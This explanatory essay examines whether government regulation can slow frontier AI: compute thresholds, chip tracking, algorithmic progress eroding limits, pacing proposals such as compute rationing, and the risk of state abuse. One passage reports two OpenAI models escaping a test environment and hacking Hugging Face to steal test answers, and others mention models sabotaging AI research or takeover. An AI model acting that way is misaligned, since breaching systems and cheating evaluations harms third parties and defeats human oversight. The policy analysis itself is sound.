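# Can government regulation slow frontier AI, and can governments be trusted with the power to do it?

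## Frontier AI scaling and the two worries about regulating it

Frontier AI regulation is the use of law to control how companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which researchers call frontier models. A few companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, and lately some heads of these companies, have argued that the systems are improving faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that governments should help slow their development. Some critics doubt that governments can do this, while others think they can but fear they would also use the power for other purposes.

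### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers start with random parameters and have the network guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast quantity of text. After each batch of guesses, a program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved those guesses. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader scores the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or do a job.

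Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total for a training run. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Of those six operations per parameter per token, two are for predicting the token and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the trained model, called inference, requires only the two prediction operations, so the same model uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. Training takes as much compute as writing 30 trillion tokens, which is why a company with enough computing power to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it at once.

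Scaling means raising a model's capability with more computing power (compute), more data and better training methods. Improvements in training methods, called algorithmic progress, let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a company uses four times as much compute as before and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. If a government froze the amount of compute, effective compute could still grow through algorithmic progress.

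Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell from the code what the finished system will try to do. Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. Checking is hard because misalignment may stay hidden until a system has more autonomy or capability, as Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a safety researcher at Google DeepMind as saying that researchers can test whether a model behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. The case for slowing AI is mostly about relative speed. Alignment has to be good enough by the time dangerous models arrive, which requires either faster progress on alignment or later models.

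### How fast capability is growing

The most quoted measure of how fast frontier AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and estimated each model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

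In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On a new and harder set of tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the older rate and by a factor of ten at the newer one. This matters for any law that works by delay, because a six-month wait now holds back more than a threefold increase, compared with a little less than one doubling before.

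The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

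A larger doubt is whether the trend extends to work that a computer can't easily check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. They designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

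*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of task that models complete inside OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Some gap is unsurprising, since daily work is messier than a test. More seriously, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The trend is therefore a good guide to work with checkable answers, but it is doubtful for other work.

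AI research includes a lot of work with checkable answers, which is why so much of the argument is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Nolan reports that by June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a model up. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

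The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress. The best outside estimate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

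After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be capable of full automation. The public has to take part of the October assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator who wanted to govern the speed of AI research would need to see that evidence.

### What "slowing AI" can mean

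People use "slowing frontier AI" to mean at least four different policies. A pause temporarily halts improvements to frontier models. A cap sets a ceiling and doesn't restrict anything below it. The ceiling is usually a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a ban or legal duties apply, and models below it can still improve through better methods. Pacing, which is looser than either, means deliberately delaying the creation of models above some level of capability while other progress continues. A release delay requires a company to wait before offering customers a model it has already trained.

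Government regulation can slow the training of new models or delay only their release. In the summer of 2026, the United States government delayed release, requiring Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks and OpenAI to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6. A rule that covers only release temporarily protects the public from misuse of the new model, and it may ease the commercial pressure to ship. But the company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one, so the rule does not address the risk of recursive self-improvement.

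It can also miss accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A halt to training, by contrast, would leave every existing model on the market, and people could still use those models to do harm.

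### From the pause letter to the White House's refusal

The public argument began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and others signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause.

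Support grew among specialists for a narrower idea, pausing only when tests reveal a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, develops such a scheme and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause in that case. The Future of Life Institute instead published a broader call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people signed it.

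On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies put their names to a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no company or country can risk slowing down alone. Mowshowitz thinks the word "pacing", rather than "pause" or "shutdown", made it easier for people who don't think it is time to act to sign. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

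Only a small share of the workforce signed the letter, so it shouldn't be taken as the workforce's view. According to one tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Still, this was an unusual request for an industry to make, and it came from people who had seen unreleased models.

On September 12, Amodei called for companies to slow down jointly under outside scrutiny, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump refused that month. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports his reasons, which were that the United States leads China and must stay ahead ("Whoever wins AI, wins") and that the companies' fears are "a hoax". Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser,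 accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to protect an early lead with rules that hold back newer rivals. These two charges are hard to reconcile, because Trump suggests the rules would ruin the leading companies while Sacks suggests they would enrich them. The argument about China depends on neither charge and is a much stronger objection.

Trump added that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart" president. In June, his administration had already shown what that could mean when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. It relied on export-control law because Congress had passed no law specific to AI safety.

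### The two worries

That episode gives some support to both worries in the debate. One is that regulation will be too weak to slow frontier AI. Legislators may do nothing or write rules that apply only at release, companies may find ways around the rules, and developers abroad may continue anyway. The other is that a state with enough power to slow frontier AI could also abuse that power. To slow companies down, officials need to know what is happening inside them and be able to stop it. They could use the same knowledge and power to punish a company that has displeased the government, or to secure the best models for the state while denying them to everyone else. State misuse here means any use of AI by a government, or by people in it, to repress, to escape legal limits or to seize power.

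Many people hold both worries at once. The two conflict because the obvious way to fix a weak rule is to give officials more power. How much they conflict depends on the rule's design. Officials have little room to play favourites when they check a number against a fixed limit, but they have a lot when they decide case by case which model is safe enough. Much of the second worry is about this discretion, the room to decide by judgement.

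The case for slowing AI by law needs five things to be true:

1. The state can reach the inputs to frontier AI, above all computing power, and can keep hold of them as methods improve.
2. Someone can write rules that would delay dangerous models and that officials could enforce.
3. Governments will in fact pass such rules and apply them, against commercial and political pressure.
4. Rivals, at home or abroad, will not simply fill the gap.
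5. The time gained is worth having, because alignment research makes good use of it.

The argument requires all five premises to hold, so it is less likely to succeed than any one of them is to be true. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be about one in three. The true figure could be much higher because the premises are not really independent. For example, a treaty that restrained China would also make it easier for Washington to restrain its own companies. Even partial success might be worth something if a few months' delay came at the right moment. But even if all five premises held, the law could still do more harm than good if the officials who gained the power to slow AI used it against their opponents or kept the strongest models for themselves.

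## Computing power as the point of control, and how long the control lasts

To slow frontier AI, a government needs to control something that developers can't do without. An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy easily, so banning an algorithm is close to banning knowledge. Computing power comes from chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. Officials can step in at any of those points.

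### Why chips are the usual target

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for regulating AI through its chips. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are also excludable, meaning a government can prevent someone from getting them, which it can't easily do with a published method. Computing power is easy to quantify, since the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run give the total number of operations. Very few companies can make the best chips.

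According to Epoch AI, a handful of firms, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, design AI chips, and most of them rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the chips. The factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones (Axios, *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline*, 2026). AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025.

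Ownership of the chips stays concentrated after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, is too big to hide, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement.

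All of this favours the United States, which is home to the five largest owners of computing power. A government with no chipmakers and few data centres has much less to control. The Netherlands and Taiwan are exceptions, because each hosts a company that the whole industry depends on.

A regulator who knows where the chips are still doesn't know what they are being used for, and so has to look inside the data centre to stop a particular training run. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Those companies also use much of their share to serve customers. OpenAI, for example, split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

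Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged that better algorithms and hardware weaken any fixed limit, that some narrow models could be dangerous without much computing power, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. They warned that control over chips could concentrate power, and advised governments not to regulate small-scale computing.

### How a government would stop a training run

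*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is the fullest recent account of what control over chips would require. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt. He asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI would still be able to. The regime he has in mind is the one described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025).

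Controlling AI through computing power starts with a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals. Four of them give a threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the highest threshold would not have blocked any known run. The lowest would ban any run more than one five-hundredth that size.

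Scher and colleagues propose strict thresholds, with a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody knows that before training it, so they limit compute, which a developer can calculate in advance.

The second step is to move every cluster above a certain size, 16 H100s in the strict proposal, into a monitored data centre. The two limits are meant to work together. A cluster of 16 H100s takes about a week to perform 10²² operations, so someone with an unregistered cluster of that size would have to run it for almost two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban.

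Inspectors then have to check what the gathered chips are doing. Ideally they could tell training from inference without reading a company's data, and let approved work continue. Barnett says these monitoring methods are still prototypes and couldn't yet withstand a hostile state. If governments didn't trust the methods, they could instead let rivals see every job that runs, or switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would also end the useful work existing models do.

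New chips need tracking from the factory so that only monitored sites receive them. Barnett thinks this is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, because few factories make them. He also wants new chips to work only if their location is verified. A server in a known place could do this by sending the chip a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

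The fifth element restricts research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on general-purpose capabilities or on training across scattered machines. Barnett believes the restraint would not last more than a few months without some restriction of this kind. To enforce it, a government might track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. He is somewhat reassured that few people can advance the frontier, since a secret programme would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed.

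Unlike counting chips, this requires an official to judge which lines of research are too general-purpose. The longer a government wants the threshold to last, the more it has to rely on this kind of discretion, which people worry the state will misuse.

Lastly, states inspect one another, because none of them would hold back for long without assurance about the rest.

The regime targets training because it uses a conspicuous number of chips. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. Barnett would let people keep using existing models, which makes the restrictions less burdensome but also makes the regime depend on stopping a dangerous model before it exists.

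### How fast a threshold wears away

Even if the ban worked and the compute used in the largest training runs stopped growing, better methods would still increase effective compute, and with it capability.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. With compute frozen, it grows threefold. Growth of this kind compounds, so the right way to compare the two rates is by their logarithms:

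share of the old pace that remains = log 3 ÷ log (5 × 3) ≈ 0.41

Under a perfect freeze, progress would therefore continue at 41% of its old pace, and a year's worth would take about two and a half years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, progress would continue at 59% of its old pace.

The freeze also looks less powerful if compute growth was going to slow anyway. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If compute growth fell to 2.5 times a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are growing, and efficiency grew threefold a year, a freeze would leave 55% of the pace expected without one.

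The same growth in efficiency also makes the threshold less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table below applies several rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The third column assumes that 16 H100s take roughly a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The last column assumes that the first dangerous model would need 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods and that the law bans training above 10²⁴, a thousandfold margin.

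| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s | How long a thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | almost 2 years | 3 years |
| 20× | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 2.3 years |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | under 3 weeks | 1.7 years |

A strict threshold would outlast most governments at the slowest rate but fail within one presidential term at the fastest. At the fastest rate, people with small unregistered clusters could soon do what only the largest companies can do now. A looser threshold with a tenfold margin would last about two years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

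How long the control lasts therefore depends heavily on how fast better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, and nobody knows that rate well. The familiar figure of a threefold reduction a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects later estimates and offers a best guess of tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The data are poor because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. The estimates also tend to assume, wrongly, that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time.

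*The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. That supports the lower figures, but the paper did not measure training costs.

The 60 in Barnett's range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis sorted recent models by benchmark score and tracked how the least training compute needed to reach each score fell over time. It fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average, and the median was 16. Results for single score levels ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000, and a critic commenting on the full post thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two unusually wasteful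 models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had driven the result, but withdrew that objection because removing them lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. Even the critic thought 3 was too low. The analysis's final estimate is 20, with a range from 2 to 200, so the bottom row of the table is better read as a bad case than as a forecast.

The high figures also need care because they measure catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. They can be used to estimate how long a threshold can keep an existing capability from people with fewer chips, but not when anyone will reach a capability that nobody has yet. Followers often catch up quickly by training on a stronger model's output, which they cannot do if the law prevents that model from being built. A limit that takes effect before a dangerous model exists should therefore last longer than one that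 takes effect afterwards.

### Whether frozen compute slows better methods too

The 41% figure is based on the assumption that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate whatever happened to compute. It probably wouldn't, because researchers need chips to find better methods and may need even more chips to benefit from them.

An earlier estimate held that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where such gains came from. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, and measured how much more compute a model needed to perform equally well without each one. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain.

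Next they compared the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help mainly in large models.

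If that is right, much of the progress credited to a steady flow of new ideas came from a few old ones that yielded larger gains as compute increased. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. A freeze on compute would then leave progress at less than 41% of its old pace.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about large models is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. The study also didn't test improvements in training data. Epoch AI suspects that these account for much of the recent progress, partly because capabilities kept rising during a year when training compute grew little.

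*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) questions whether capability would eventually level off if compute stopped growing. It would have to if good methods need large scale, but researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because that was what they had. Under a freeze, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well with less compute, and nobody knows how many exist.

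Companies also need chips to run the experiments they use to develop better methods. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A freeze on all of a company's chips would force it to ration those experiments.

A ban on training runs above a compute threshold would not slow algorithmic progress. It stops the largest runs, but the company keeps its chips and can use them for thousands of smaller experiments below the limit. Meanwhile the stock of chips keeps growing, so anyone who broke a pause could catch up faster the longer it had lasted, as Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Freezing compute and capping training runs could therefore have opposite effects on algorithmic progress, though people often talk about them as if they were the same policy. Barnett's regime caps training runs,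 which is why it also needs restrictions on research.

### Getting round a training limit

Better methods erode a threshold even if everybody obeys it. There are also several ways to gain capability without a large, visible training run.

One is to use more compute when running a model, by having it reason for longer before answering or make many attempts and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of thresholds, because it can change how dangerous a model is without adding to its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The capacity for this sort of work is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power.

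Barnett replies that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, then only large clusters can make it dangerous, and his regime already monitors those. This is reasonable, but it requires inspectors to judge what a model is being used for as well as whether someone is training it, a more intrusive job than checking for training alone.

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could use scattered hardware to evade current thresholds at extra cost, and that chip registries, whistleblower protection and inspections would restore much of the control. Epoch AI was less concerned in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The largest decentralized projects had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models, and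 although they were growing 20-fold a year, Epoch doubted that they would catch up this decade.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of developer. Epoch considered volunteers and small companies pooling spare machines. It thought the method was feasible but doubted that they could gather enough chips. Rahman considered a rich developer determined to evade the law. The technique is also becoming ordinary engineering, as Google DeepMind (2026) has described training a model across distant sites at internet-scale bandwidth. Either kind of developer would still need a very large number of chips, which is why *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that controls on chip sales stay relevant even if data centre size stops mattering.

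That makes missing chips a more basic problem. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, so investigators can't trace them through payments or shipping documents. Barnett also expects that states may stockpile chips if they foresee a ban, and that some will refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

Inspectors could account for 99% of the world's AI chips and still miss enough for a forbidden training run, if one organisation held the missing ones. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 157,000, more than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. Good tracking of new chips would at least stop the hidden stock from growing. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power over the internet instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large places.

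The hardest case is a model that somebody has already trained. The leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a company that honestly deleted a model couldn't prove to a foreign government that no copy survived. Once a dangerous model exists, restraint means watching everyone who might run it, and running it may take only a few chips.

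People can also improve or imitate an existing model with little compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can keep most of the large model's ability with a small share of the compute. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, the copy kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

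Scher and colleagues try to address this by banning further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that predate their agreement. For a model as large as the biggest known one, 1% of pretraining would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule would stop the most ambitious improvements. Improvements that use less than 10²³ FLOP would still be legal, and those below 10²² FLOP would not be monitored.

### What a government could not undo

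Barnett sorts the ways of losing control into four groups containing fifteen pathways, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Erosion of the threshold | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
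| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run autonomously | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Everything in the first column is knowledge or software. Governments can in principle hunt for lost chips, at great expense, and President Trump or a successor could reverse his refusal to slow AI. But the methods that researchers publish in the meantime will remain public.

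The pathways also reinforce one another. As methods improve, the same work takes fewer chips, so untracked chips matter more and inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. If a dangerous model could do AI research, tracking human researchers would be far less useful.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement alone, not based on measurements, and he says that nobody can identify the point of no return for any pathway. He concludes that governments should act early. The same reasoning would support acting early at any date, so its strength depends on how burdensome the first steps are. A register of large chip holdings and research into monitoring would restrict almost nobody, and both would be useful for milder policies than a ban. Limits on selling chips to small buyers would burden those buyers from the start, and restrictions on research would be a much greater burden.

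The regime may also be starting late by its own standards. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful successor, and he would allow free use of today's models because he judges that they don't meet this definition. Two months after his paper, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up the company's work on new models. Together, the two documents suggest that governments may already need to monitor how the leading companies use their models, as well as how they train them.

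## Rules that would slow development, from a full pause to a speed limit

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would restrict AI research directly, unlike a cap on large training runs. They would limit how much computing power a company spends on research, which models may help with it, or how much risk it creates.

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes the widest range of rules. It is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, which drafted the proposals in about a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and calls them tentative. They are a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group would begin with the pause, which is the easiest to enforce, and work towards the risk ceiling, which it thought would be the best rule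 if officials could run it well.

### A pause with the chips still running

Under this pause, each company could use its compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave any spare compute idle. It could keep earning revenue but would have no chips for training or experiments. Auditors would only need to confirm that every job served an outside customer. The group thinks the US government could impose this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until a rule that lets training resume is ready.

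A company that expected the pause could generate a large stock of training data beforehand. Its engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run models, so the same chips would do more once the pause ended. The most direct way to evade the rule would be to disguise research as customer use. An outside firm could pose as a customer, use the model to produce training data and sell the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on any data produced by customers' use of their models.

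A pause would delay frontier AI by roughly its own length, less any progress companies store up in the meantime. The group doubts that the United States could hold back alone for more than about a year before Chinese developers caught up.

### Rationing computing power

A milder rule would let training continue on a small share of compute. The group suggests that at least 70% of a company's compute should go to customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

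The obvious way for a company to get around this is to call its capability research safety research. A lot of work is both, and the company's researchers understand it better than any auditor. The group proposes that auditors instead check whether the company has published the work, which is easier. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would then pay for the compute and give the results to its competitors.

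Researchers may also run an experiment on a less realistic system if publishing it would reveal how a company builds its best models. The group would let companies withhold details such as a model's architecture. It would start with a safety share of 5% and raise it to 25% once the work seemed to be improving safety without adding much capability.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on the group's blog in November, proposes a simpler version that would cap the share of compute going to capability research at 15%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the period of rapid self-improvement they expect. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use that time to agree on something more durable.

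In Larsen and Dean's example, an unrestricted company puts 64% of its compute into capability research. A 15% cap would cut that by about three quarters, but a percentage cap allows more research as the company buys more chips. If the company's total compute grew 2.5 times a year, its capability research would be back to the original amount after about 19 months. Capping it at a fixed amount of compute would avoid this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a cap of 10% of the compute the company had at the end of 2026, or a cap of zero.

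Enforcing a cap requires knowing what every chip is doing. Larsen and Dean would have each company log all its jobs, with the user, the type of chip and the hours. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and an independent auditor would verify the published totals. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic method would not withstand a company under pressure to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error would be two-fifths of the 15% allowance.

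The sorting also needs a definition that companies can't escape by relabelling their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does would work perfectly. Each exception makes the rule less burdensome but easier to game. They would allow some exceptions, for safety work and for serving customers, but would rather count harmless work as capability research than exempt real capability research.

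The benefit of rationing compute may not come mainly from delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but in the baseline case it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

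On those figures, the safety share would matter more than the customer share. But Gan's model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't show what a long delay would achieve. It also assumes that more compute produces more knowledge about safety.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that regulators specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and wait until a company crosses a threshold before encouraging it to move resources to other uses. This would avoid an unnecessary slowdown, but someone would have to choose the right threshold beforehand and notice in time that a company had crossed it.

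### Research with older models

The AI Futures Project's alternative to rationing would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train and sell new models. The public would get each model before companies could use it to build its successor, which is the reverse of current practice. This would give everyone outside the companies more time to respond.

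The rule has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate suggests, a nine-month-old model has less than a fifth of the newest model's horizon. If they double every seven months, the older rate, it has about two-fifths of that horizon. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, because if they are right it will hold developers back only a little. The delay also postpones when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

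Auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Companies could also cheat more crudely, by running the newest model on chips that nobody is watching. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this threatens almost every rule of this kind, including those that never mention compute, and that all of them need the same verified accounts of compute use as a compute cap.

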